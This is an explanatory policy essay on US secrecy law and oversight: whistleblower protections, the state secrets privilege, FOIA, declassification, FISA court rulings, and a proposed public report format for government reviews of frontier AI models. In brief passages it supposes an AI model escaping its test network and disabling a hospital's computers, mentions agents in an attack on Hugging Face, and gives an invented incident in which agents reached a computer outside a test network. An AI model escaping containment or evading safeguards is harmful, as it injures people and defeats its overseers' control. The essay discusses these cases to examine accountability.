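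After trying the official channels, Drake had also been in contact with a Baltimore Sun reporter. He said he gave her nothing classified, but no whistleblower law protected the contact, so the government had some reason to investigate him. John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues in the office, which was supposed to protect Drake, had exposed him to prosecutors and destroyed documents that might have helped his defense.

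Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, was among those who drew conclusions from the case. In 2013 he gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents and said that official channels did not protect someone in his position. DeVine's history supports Snowden's claim, since contractors did not get specific protection from reprisals until January 2018. An agency that punishes people for using lawful channels may encourage leaks.

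The protections are stronger now but still depend heavily on the executive branch. Agencies may not dismiss or demote someone, or take away their clearance, because of a lawful disclosure. Employees who lose a clearance can appeal within the agency but can't sue over it. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* explains that employees and contractors may then ask Fox's office for an external review. Its panels can recommend a remedy, but the agency head does not have to accept it. At the end of March 2026, the office was still evaluating 28 requests. It had completed six reprisal investigations in the previous six months and partly upheld one.

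### The 2027 intelligence bill

The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would fix the delays in security instructions by requiring inspectors general to give complainants guidance within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the committees. Another section would give the committees early warning of a case like Drake's by requiring an intelligence agency to tell them when it refers a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

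Senator Ron Wyden welcomed the seven-day rule but warned in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report that complainants would still have to submit the details to agency directors, who might retaliate. The bill also omits whistleblower protections that the committee had approved in earlier years, in some cases five years in a row. Wyden proposed an amendment to restore them, but the committee rejected it 9 to 8 along party lines. The report's summary of the bill lists no new law enforcement powers for Fox's office.

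### An AI company employee and a cleared contractor

An engineer at an AI company who does no classified work can report concerns to a wider range of people than a cleared contractor can, but may have weaker legal protection.

| | AI company employee, unclassified work | Employee of an intelligence contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they may tell | Regulators, Congress or the press, within the limits of trade secret law and their contract | Supervisors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees |
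| Protection from reprisal | Mostly state law | Federal law, which agencies enforce |
| Right to sue | Yes, under California law for some staff | None over the loss of a clearance |
| Risk in going to the press | Dismissal or a lawsuit | The same, loss of clearance, and possibly prison |

Company agreements can silence people too. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

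Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to suitable managers. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who discovers a danger by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Neither law gives people a clear right to go to the press. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

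No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and House members introduced a matching bill. The bills would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to federal officials, Congress or their managers. Those who faced reprisals could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if it did not decide within 180 days. The bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

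If the government classified an AI company's work, engineers doing that work for an intelligence agency could use the procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Engineers on a Pentagon project outside the intelligence agencies could go to the Pentagon's inspector general, but would still need the Pentagon's approval to take special access material to Congress. A colleague without a clearance who came across classified information could also report it to an intelligence agency's inspector general. Since December 2024, the law has treated such a disclosure as authorized if the person follows the security procedures.

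## Courts and the state secrets privilege

A court can order the government or a company to compensate someone it has harmed, which an inspector general cannot do. But the injured person has to prove the claim, and much of the proof is usually in the other side's files. In an ordinary lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses before trial. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security, so a person with a good claim can lose.

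### From the formal claim to dismissal

Judges developed the privilege as a rule of evidence, although the government argues that it also comes from the Constitution. The modern version dates from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Only the government can claim the privilege or give it up. The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim it after personally considering the matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022), the government can intervene in a lawsuit between private parties to claim the privilege. A contractor may therefore benefit from a privilege that it could not claim itself.

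The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge examines the claim of privilege. If the circumstances are convincing enough, the judge should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private. Officials often support a claim with two sworn declarations, a public one and a classified one that only the judge sees.

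If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence leaves the case, and no need is great enough to bring it back. The plaintiff may continue with whatever other evidence there is. The Ninth Circuit's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) lists three ways in which the case can end instead:

- The plaintiff cannot prove the basic elements of the claim without the secret evidence.
- The defendant cannot present a valid defense without it.
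- The subject of the lawsuit is itself a secret, as when the estate of a Civil War spy sued for his pay.

The second and third can defeat a plaintiff who has plenty of public evidence. In a criminal case, the government must drop the prosecution if it will not disclose secrets that the accused needs for a defense. When it is the defendant in a civil case, it can withhold secrets without having to give up its case.

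Nobody knows how many people have lost claims because of the state secrets privilege. *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case* (Stephens, 2003) relayed an estimate that the government had claimed the privilege about two dozen times in 50 years. The estimate could not include people who never sued because they expected to lose. In a 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States*, Department of Justice lawyers acknowledged that many cases had been dismissed and others settled because of the privilege.

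### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber took off with 13 people aboard to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

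The trial judge ordered the government to hand over the papers. The secretary of the Air Force then claimed that the plane had been on a secret mission, and the Air Force's top lawyer swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified. The judge proposed to read the papers himself to check for secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him.

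In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not leave control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But he reasoned that the plane had been testing secret equipment at a time of military buildup, so the report might well mention it. He also thought the widows had shown little need for the report because they had not accepted the offer to question the survivors. The majority ruled without reading the report, which no lower-court judge had read either.

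The case went back to the trial court. The widows' lawyers apparently questioned the survivors, and the widows then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

### Whether the report held real secrets

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned from an internet search that the government had declassified old accident reports, and she ordered the one on her father's crash. Stephens reports that the investigators blamed the Air Force for not modifying the bomber's exhaust assembly as ordered. The fire apparently started there. The Air Force had also failed to brief the civilians properly on emergency procedures. Stephens's publication, *Inside the Air Force*, reviewed the papers and found no obviously sensitive material.

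The families argued that officials had lied to the courts to hide negligence. The Supreme Court refused to reopen the case in June 2003, so they started again in a lower court. They wanted the difference between the award and the settlement, which came to more than $1 million with interest. They lost there and on appeal, and in 2006 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The Department of Justice defended the original claim. The papers named the unit, the 3150th Electronics Squadron, and revealed that its projects needed aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. The government said these details could have led a spy to Project Banshee, an attempt to build a pilotless guided missile. The report also described repairs for the B-29's engine problems. The Soviet Union already knew the bomber's design because it was building its own copy, but the American repairs might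 have helped its mechanics.

In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit accepted a broad reading of the secretary's claim. He had objected to disclosing the airplane's mission or "its operation or performance", and the judges took "its" to mean the bomber as well as the equipment. The widows' own lawyers had read it that way in their brief to the Supreme Court. But the judges were deciding only whether officials had committed fraud, and a sworn statement with a reasonable truthful meaning could not be perjury. They did not have to decide whether the report contained secrets about the mission, and they doubted that anyone could tell, 50 years later, which details would have interested a Soviet spy.

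The government's reading plausibly defends it against the charge of lying, but does much less to justify withholding the whole report. A judge could have removed the squadron's name, the altitude and the technical repairs, and still told the widows that the Air Force had not carried out an ordered modification. The government's 2006 brief conceded that there was no sign that the B-29's tendency to engine fires was classified at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of *In the Name of National Security*, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the justices could have had the report examined in private or upheld the award.

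### The Groom Lake suits

Groom Lake, a secret Air Force site in Nevada, is better known as Area 51. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998) describes how workers there, including sheet metal worker Wally Kasza, began working with a law clinic at George Washington University. They alleged that the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and they blamed the smoke for cancers, breathing trouble and skin rashes.

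In 1994 workers and a worker's widow filed two suits under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, which citizens can enforce in court. One suit accused the Air Force of mishandling waste, and the other accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the site and publish its findings. The plaintiffs mainly wanted court orders to make both agencies obey the law.

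The Air Force refused nearly every request for information. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, claimed the privilege over several categories of material, including "security sensitive environmental data". The trial judge read classified declarations in private and found the plaintiffs' need compelling, but upheld the privilege. The Air Force then pointed out that every claim against it depended on proving that the site had hazardous waste, and that the privilege covered any evidence on that question. The judge ruled in its favor.

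The plaintiffs thought it absurd to treat the existence of waste as a state secret. The Air Force relied on the mosaic theory, which holds that an adversary can combine harmless details into a revealing picture. Burned materials might, for example, indicate what an aircraft's coating contained. The theory is sometimes true, but a judge has no obvious way to tell when it isn't, because almost any fact could be revealing when combined with others.

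The suit against the EPA had more effect. After the plaintiffs filed it, the agency inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995 and gave its report to Nevada officials with clearances. It also signed an agreement with the Air Force on future compliance. The act requires the EPA to publish such reports, and the judge found no exception for classified ones. But the act lets the president exempt a federal site when the country's "paramount interest" requires it, and President Clinton did so. His exemption, in the Federal Register (1995), covered any waste rule that would require disclosing classified information about the site to unauthorized people. It lasted one year, and the White House (2002) was still renewing it seven years later.

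The base still had to follow the rules on handling waste despite the exemption. Cleared inspectors could check whether it did, but the public could not. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit upheld nearly all of the trial judge's decisions. It held that Congress had not replaced the privilege when it gave the president the power to grant exemptions, so the government could use both. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November. Wally Kasza had died by then, and the government never officially told the workers what had burned in the trenches, information that could have helped their doctors.

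### The A-12 contract dispute

Secrecy also cost the government money in the dispute over the Navy's cancelled A-12. After ending the contract in January 1991, the Navy demanded that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas return about $1.35 billion it had paid them for work it had not accepted. The companies replied that their failure was excused because the government had withheld what it knew about building stealth aircraft. To prove this, they needed information about two secret Air Force planes, the B-2 and the F-117.

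The government gave ten members of the companies' legal team special access to both programs, four of them at the most sensitive level. In March 1993 a former Navy official, questioned under oath by both sides, revealed secrets that neither legal team was authorized to know. Lawyers quoted the unclassified transcript in public filings, and security officials took a month to notice. Another session in July revealed more. The Air Force warned that even innocent questions had become too risky, and the trial court stopped further inquiry into what the government had known.

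Both sides had persuasive evidence by then, but the trial judge thought any ruling without the hidden facts "would be a sham". The courts therefore refused to decide the companies' defense. They still heard the government's claim and eventually ruled that the companies had defaulted.

In May 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result. It held in *General Dynamics v. United States*, which FindLaw reproduces, that if secrecy prevents a court from trying a plausible defense, the government cannot win the claim that the defense answers. The justices left the money where it was when the lawsuit began, an outcome Justice Antonin Scalia described as "rough, very rough, equity". The companies kept the disputed $1.35 billion but could not get a further $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

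This is fairer than the treatment of the B-29 widows, because the government also lost something by keeping its secret. But the ruling applies to government contracts, and Scalia noted that contractors could protect themselves by negotiating the timing of their payments. A contractor that builds a secret AI model could do the same, but someone injured by the model would have no contract through which to negotiate protection.

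### Two rulings in 2022

In March 2022 the Supreme Court decided two more cases on the privilege, both for the government. In one, Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison, for use in a Polish criminal investigation. News reports had long placed the prison in Poland. The Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm the location and that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation, so the case should be dismissed. A leak therefore does not necessarily make a fact usable in court.

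The next day, in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled against three Muslim men from California who said the FBI had spied on them illegally. A surveillance law lets judges examine secret material in private to decide whether surveillance was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Court that this law does not displace the privilege, because Congress can limit the privilege only in clear language. The Court did not decide whether the government's evidence was privileged or whether the trial judge had been right to dismiss the men's claims. If Congress gave people a right to sue over secret AI systems and wanted to limit the privilege in those suits, it would have to say so explicitly.

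### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records without suing or giving a reason. Its first exemption covers records that are properly classified under the president's executive order. An agency using this exemption must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the classified material.

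In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges in Freedom of Information Act cases could not review whether a record was properly classified. The ruling went against Representative Patsy Mink and other members of Congress, who had requested reports on an underground nuclear test in Alaska. The next year Congress overrode President Ford's veto and amended the act to let judges read the records in private and decide for themselves whether the classification is proper.

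Judges rarely order the disclosure of classified records. They give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn explanation and usually accept it if it is detailed and plausible and nothing suggests bad faith. Requesters have difficulty supplying evidence of error because they have not seen the record. Officials' public statements can change the result. In 2014, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the release of much of a legal memo on killing an American citizen with a drone, partly because officials had already discussed its reasoning in public.

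The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for classified information would probably cover the NSA's benchmark for frontier models. A 1959 law also lets the agency withhold information about its activities whether or not it is classified. The White House's framework for testing the models is apparently unclassified. The president's immediate staff are outside the act, but a requester could ask the Treasury or Homeland Security for a copy. To withhold it, those departments would have to rely on another exemption, such as the ones for internal deliberations and confidential business information. The exemption for deliberations is a poor fit for a finished framework that is already in use.

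### A person injured by a secret model

Suppose a model being developed in secret escapes its test network and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers brain damage as a result.

| What the patient must prove | Evidence available outside | What the government could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model caused the failure | Hospital logs, reports by security firms | The model's own logs, and possibly the project's existence |
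| Somebody was careless | Public guidance on containing AI agents | Safety tests, staff warnings, the decision to run the test |
| The failure caused the injury | Medical records, expert witnesses | Probably little |

The patient might never learn whom to sue. If they did, the government could argue that the project itself was a secret and ask the court to dismiss the case at once. A public announcement that one of the project's models had escaped would weaken that argument considerably, even without technical details.

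Other legal rules would make the patient's case harder. The government is generally not liable for officials' policy judgments, and a contractor that followed a government-approved design may be protected too. The contractor loses this protection if it hid a danger it knew about, but the proof would be in classified files.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over the anti-missile gun on the frigate USS *Stark*. After an Iraqi missile attack killed 37 sailors on the ship in 1987, survivors and relatives sued the gun's makers, alleging that it was defective. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 1992 because a trial would have exposed military secrets. The privilege can also keep courts from reviewing claims of falsified tests. Nira Schwartz, a former employee of the contractor TRW, alleged that it had falsified tests of whether a missile defense system could tell warheads from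 decoys. Stephens reports that a court dismissed her suit in 2003 after the government claimed the privilege.

Someone injured by a commercial model would be in a stronger position than someone injured by a classified one, because they could demand the developer's logs and test results. But if the NSA had tested the model, the government could intervene to keep the agency's classified findings out of the case. Those findings might be the best evidence that the developer had been warned.

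### Cleared lawyers and closed hearings

Defenders of lawsuits over secret programs reply that courts can protect secrets without dismissing cases. Judges already read classified evidence in private, and a 1980 law lets them replace secret documents with summaries in criminal trials. Lawyers with clearances have represented prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. In Abu Zubaydah's case, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that code words could have hidden the location of the CIA prison. Justice Elena Kagan, writing separately, would have let the trial judge separate the location from unclassified facts about how the CIA had treated him.

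Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill in 2008 to make some of these methods standard. The bill, which did not pass, would have required judges to examine the disputed evidence itself and the government to provide an unclassified substitute where possible. Fisher told senators in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that Congress was the right body to supply such procedures.

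The A-12 case is the strongest evidence against this reply, since secrets leaked even though the government had cleared some of the lawyers. But the March 1993 leak came from a witness in an unclassified session, and the transcript then circulated freely. A secure room and a review of the transcript before release would have contained much of the damage. The risk from lawyers asking questions close to a secret is harder to remove, because each refusal to answer can be a clue. For example, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the government kept claiming the privilege after opening the B-2 and F-117 files, which suggested that it had other stealth programs.

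Closed review also puts the plaintiff at a disadvantage. The government, which may be the defendant, decides who gets a clearance. A cleared lawyer cannot tell the client what the files contain or ask an uncleared engineer whether the government's explanation makes sense. The judge may know nothing about AI and would probably need an independent expert, who would also need access to the files.

These problems are smaller when the disputed evidence is limited and the injured person needs only part of it. A judge could have read the B-29 accident report in an afternoon, while the logs of a thousand AI agents would take far longer. But the patient might need only the few pages showing who turned off a safeguard and when. If even those pages are too secret to disclose, Congress can pay victims without a trial, as it eventually did for some people exposed to radiation.

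## Declassification and unclassified reporting required by law

Some laws and executive orders require officials to publish facts about secret programs without being asked, so disclosure does not depend on someone outside the government knowing enough to sue or file an information request. The delay ranges from about a month for the yearly total of intelligence spending to 25 years or more for old files.

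### Waiting 25 years

Under Executive Order 13526, a classified record of permanent historical value loses its classification automatically on December 31 of the year it turns 25, even if nobody has reviewed it. President Clinton introduced the rule in 1995 because agencies without a deadline had let old classified records accumulate. Extensions delayed its full effect until the end of 2006.

An agency can keep a record secret for longer under one of nine exemptions. These cover, for example, information that would identify a human source, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or reveal a current weakness in important systems. The agency proposes what to exempt, and the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel approves or rejects the proposal. After 50 years, the remaining exemptions mainly cover human sources and key weapon designs. The rule does not apply to nuclear Restricted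 Data.

The panel's members are senior officials from the National Archives and the departments and agencies that classify most of the information. They also hear appeals when an agency refuses someone's request to declassify a particular document. The panel has released at least some more text in most of the appeals it has decided, which suggests that agencies withhold too much even when they review a document for release. But people appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, so these cases may not be typical. Appeals can also take years.

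Historians owe much of what they know about the Cold War to this rule, but it is far too slow for AI. Records about a model the government tested in 2026 would normally open at the end of 2051, too late for a warning about the model to help developers.

### A board that could overrule the agencies

Congress sometimes orders agencies to release records on a particular subject sooner than they otherwise would. In 1992 it passed a law on records of President Kennedy's assassination, with a presumption that all of them should be public. The law also created a review board of five private citizens with clearances. The board could order an agency to release a document, and only the president could overrule it.

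Before closing in 1998, the board voted on more than 27,000 documents that agencies had censored and persuaded them to release over 33,000 others. One file contained a 1962 proposal by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to stage attacks as a pretext for invading Cuba. The board succeeded partly because agencies had to justify each deletion to people who did not work for them.

The law set a final deadline of October 2017, but Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed the release of some records. Trump ordered the rest released in 2025, and the hurried release exposed the Social Security numbers of living people. That mistake is a fair argument for reviewing records before release, but it hardly justifies taking 33 years to release them.

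### The Openness Initiative

The Atomic Energy Act let the Department of Energy declassify nuclear information, with the Pentagon's agreement where it concerned the military use of weapons. In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary used this existing authority to announce that the United States had carried out 204 undisclosed nuclear tests, about a fifth of its total. She also acknowledged the plutonium injections, which led to the presidential inquiry into radiation experiments.

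In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of the government's plutonium. The government had produced or acquired 111.4 metric tons over 50 years and could not account for 2.8 tons of it. The department attributed much of this gap to measurement errors and material stuck in equipment. The history showed that an agency could publish totals, even with an embarrassing gap, without revealing weapon designs.

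A policy that depends on officials' discretion can also be reversed. In the late 1990s Congress, worried that agencies were accidentally releasing nuclear data in old files, ordered extra reviews that slowed declassification across the government. Administrations have also reversed each other on disclosing the size of the nuclear stockpile. The Obama administration published it in 2010, the first Trump administration stopped after releasing the 2017 figure, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021. During the gap, the public could not tell whether the number was rising or falling.

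### Rulings of the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes. Its largest subject in recent years has been Section 702, a 2008 law that let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Americans' messages to those foreigners end up in the same databases, and the FBI can search for them.

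Since 2015, the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* has required the government to publish the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's significant rulings. The director of national intelligence, after consulting the attorney general, decides what to release and may delete passages. The director can withhold a whole ruling to protect national security or intelligence methods, but must then publish a summary of the ruling's legal conclusions. In 2024 Congress limited the declassification review to 180 days.

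The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complained that more than a year after the change, the government had released no ruling from before June 2015 under the new law. According to the ACLU, the government argued that the duty did not apply to rulings older than the law. In its *Plaintiff’s Reply ISO Cross MPSJ* (2018), EFF was still contesting officials' decision to withhold six significant opinions in full.

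Newer rulings have told the public a good deal.

| Ruling | Published | Delay | Violation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks | 22 months | The NSA collected tens of thousands of purely domestic emails a year | The NSA tightened its handling rules in 2011 |
| April 2017 | May 2017 | 15 days | NSA analysts broke limits on searching for Americans | The NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target |
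| October 2018 | October 2019 | 12 months | The FBI made large numbers of unjustified searches | The FBI agreed to record its reasons for viewing Americans' messages |
| November 2020 | April 2021 | 5 months | The judge saw signs of widespread improper FBI searches | The court approved another year of collection |
| April 2022 | May 2023 | 13 months | More than 278,000 improper FBI searches | Congress wrote stricter search rules into law in 2024 |
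| March 2026 | Not by late October | Over 7 months | Reportedly, filters that bypassed the 2024 rules | The court reportedly ordered changes to the filters |

The count of 278,000 searches appears in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Locke Step. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) confirms that FBI analysts improperly searched for information related to the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 Capitol riot. According to a letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the searches also covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The public learned of the protest searches about three years after the protests.

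Agencies had usually begun repairs before the public knew of the problems, because the court had demanded them. Publication mattered more for later legislation. Anyone who read the rulings of 2018, 2020 and 2022 together could see that the FBI's repairs had not worked, and Congress had that record when it passed the 2024 law. The law did not go as far as privacy groups wanted. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

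Some basic facts stay secret. Lawfare's *Summary* of the November 2020 ruling notes that the government redacted the number of surveillance programs the court was approving.

The surveillance rulings are informative because an independent judge writes down what an agency did wrong. Executive Order 14409 gives judges no role in the AI reviews, so the testing of frontier models produces no comparable record to release.

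### The ruling the public has not seen

On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of collection but criticized how agencies searched the results. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes reporting by Wired and the New York Times. Analysts had used filters to narrow a large set of messages to those of one American. The court reportedly held that this was a search for that person, subject to the 2024 law's requirements for approvals, written reasons and records. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

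The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked the administration to publish the ruling by May 15, but it did not. Senator Wyden (2026) then wrote to his colleagues on June 3 that the ruling described "serious abuses" and that a classified letter with the details was available to them in a secure office. Senators could read about the findings there before voting, without their constituents having the same access.

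The House voted 218 to 198 against a short extension of Section 702, mainly because Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. The law lapsed on June 12 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Collection continues under the March order until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Leading members of both parties wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets.

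The statute sets a 180-day deadline that runs from the start of the declassification review, and officials control when the review starts. Critics say the administration broke the law on September 13, but they count from the date of the ruling, as does Baratta (2026) in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, so that date is open to dispute. A letter from the committee leaders, which Senator Wyden read into the record on April 30, said the review was already under way. His office quotes the letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. Even if the review had begun on April 30, the deadline would have been October 27. On October 29, Laperruque (2026) was still asking for the ruling in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

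A pending appeal might justify redacting parts of the ruling, but it would not explain the missing summary, which the law requires even when the ruling must stay secret. The year before, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had released a March ruling by September 12 (ODNI, 2025). The law sets no penalty for a late release and does not make the ruling public automatically when the deadline passes.

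Meanwhile, the administration published information that supported renewal. IBTimes UK, citing Wired, reports that seven official fact sheets from March left out the court's criticism. One, dated eight days after the ruling, stated that the FBI had followed the rules in 98.9 percent of its searches for Americans. Each fact sheet may have been accurate, but readers could not judge that figure without knowing that a court had just objected to how agencies searched.

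### Yearly numbers

Statistics are published sooner than rulings. ODNI began publishing annual surveillance figures in 2014, and Congress has since made many of them mandatory. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), released in April, lists 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, up a fifth from the year before. The report doesn't identify the targets, and it often doesn't explain why a number changed, because ODNI says it can't always do so without revealing sensitive information.

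In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 American identities in its reports at other agencies' request, almost twice as many as the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. An American identity can also belong to a company, and agencies often need it to warn a victim. Without this explanation, the increase might look like a rush to spy on Americans.

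The choice of starting year also affects the apparent trend. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, highlights a 94 percent fall in the FBI's searches for Americans, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But searches rose 34 percent between 2024 and 2025.

The dispute over filters raises a more serious problem because it concerns what agencies count as a search. Laperruque, in an article reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, argues that agencies could omit filtered searches from the yearly totals as well as avoid auditing them. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the improvement in compliance therefore cannot be taken at face value. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a favorable account on a legal blog, replies that officials had not originally seen filtering as a separate search and that the FBI now records it as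 one. This answers the charge of bad faith better than the doubt about the numbers. Nobody outside the government can say how much of the fall in searches came from agents searching less.

Officials writing an AI report would face the same difficulty. They could count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part. They could honestly report either number, provided they explained it and used the same method the next year.

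Reports can also stop appearing. Congress let the annual reports on Pentagon special access programs lapse in 2021, and Naval Reactors issued no overview for four years. A report may be missing because of a staff shortage, a policy change or bad news, and outsiders have little way to tell which.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is meant to provide the context that statistics lack. Its five members may read classified files and publish what classification allows. In 2014 a majority of them concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis. The board also found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the collection the following year.

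In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member, Republican Beth Williams. The board needs three members to conduct oversight business. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in district court that May, but an appeals court put the decision on hold. The judges then waited for the Supreme Court to rule in a similar case (Al-Mateen, Shuchart et al., 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The appeals court had heard argument by November 17, 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

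PCLOB's staff still produced the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), dated April 2. The report found Section 702 valuable and the FBI's compliance much improved, but it also raised the concern that the new rules had made agents too reluctant to search the data for Americans. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes an ACLU lawyer who dismissed the report as the work of one member hostile to civil liberties. A spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024.

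The staff report is more useful than its critics say, because it described the FBI's filter and gave examples of threats that searches had helped stop. But on a full board, other members could have read the same secret files and published a dissent, and in April 2026 there was nobody to write one. The board also would not automatically cover secret AI, because Congress limited it to measures against terrorism.

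### The intelligence budget

The fastest disclosure is a single figure, the total that Congress gave the National Intelligence Program. A 2007 law, which followed a recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, requires the director of national intelligence to publish it within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The president can waive this requirement but must explain why to Congress. ExecutiveGov reports that the total was $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, compared with $73.3 billion in 2025 and $76.5 billion in 2024. The Pentagon separately disclosed $31 billion for military intelligence.

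Intelligence officials had resisted publishing the total for decades, arguing that changes in it could alert an adversary to a new program. There is no public evidence of this happening, and the Pentagon now says that disclosing its own total puts no secret activity at risk. The total is safe to publish partly because it reveals so little. The $4.8 billion increase might include a large AI project or none, and the division of the money among agencies stays secret. Even the increase is hard to interpret, because ODNI said its 2024 and 2025 totals included supplemental funding but did not say so for 2026.

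Disclosing the total would not have exposed the NRO's hidden reserve either, because the total counts the money Congress appropriates and doesn't show how much of it an agency has left unspent.

### A sample report on AI reviews

In August 2026, soon after the White House decided not to publish its framework for testing frontier models, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposed a minimum of public reporting. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may review powerful models before release and keep technical findings secret, but she wants it to disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and its outcome. She compares this to export controls on encryption, where officials published the key lengths that triggered the rules and classified their assessment methods.

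She asks for yearly statistics, an unclassified summary for Congress, a public log of waivers and extensions, and prompt notice of any restriction and the reason for it. After each review, the release would proceed, proceed with conditions, go to a limited set of users, wait a fixed time for more evidence, or be restricted under a named law.

The draft below uses these proposals and adds entries on incidents and withheld information. All the figures are invented.

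| Entry | Sample text for fiscal 2027 | Could it reveal a capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Models reviewed | The government completed 12 reviews of models from 6 developers. Two more are under way. | Unlikely as a total. Naming an unreleased model could show that it had crossed the secret threshold. |
| Duration | The median review took 22 days. The longest took 41. | Unlikely, unless readers can tell which model took longest. |
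| Outcomes | Proceed: 6. Proceed with conditions: 3. Limited users: 1. Delay: 1. Restriction: 1. | Possibly. With so few models, readers may match an outcome to a product. |
| Restrictions | On March 3 the Commerce Department restricted one model under export controls because of its cyber capabilities. It lifted the restriction after 24 days. | Yes, in general terms. The method of attack stays secret. |
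| Incidents | Testers recorded 4 control incidents. In one, agents reached a computer outside the test network. Testers told its owner within two days. | Yes. It shows that a model got past a barrier. |
| Waivers and extensions | Officials extended 3 reviews beyond 30 days and waived one reporting deadline. The inspector general has the reasons. | Unlikely without the technical reasons. |
| Information withheld | Officials left one incident out of this report and described it to the intelligence committees. | Slightly. It tells an adversary that something happened. |

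Officials could reduce the risk from small numbers by publishing ranges. Technology companies already do this when they report how many secret government demands for data they receive, using ranges such as 0 to 499. With only a dozen models, though, a range wide enough to hide one outcome would hide most of the others, so it would be better to delay publishing a sensitive entry until developers had repaired the fault.

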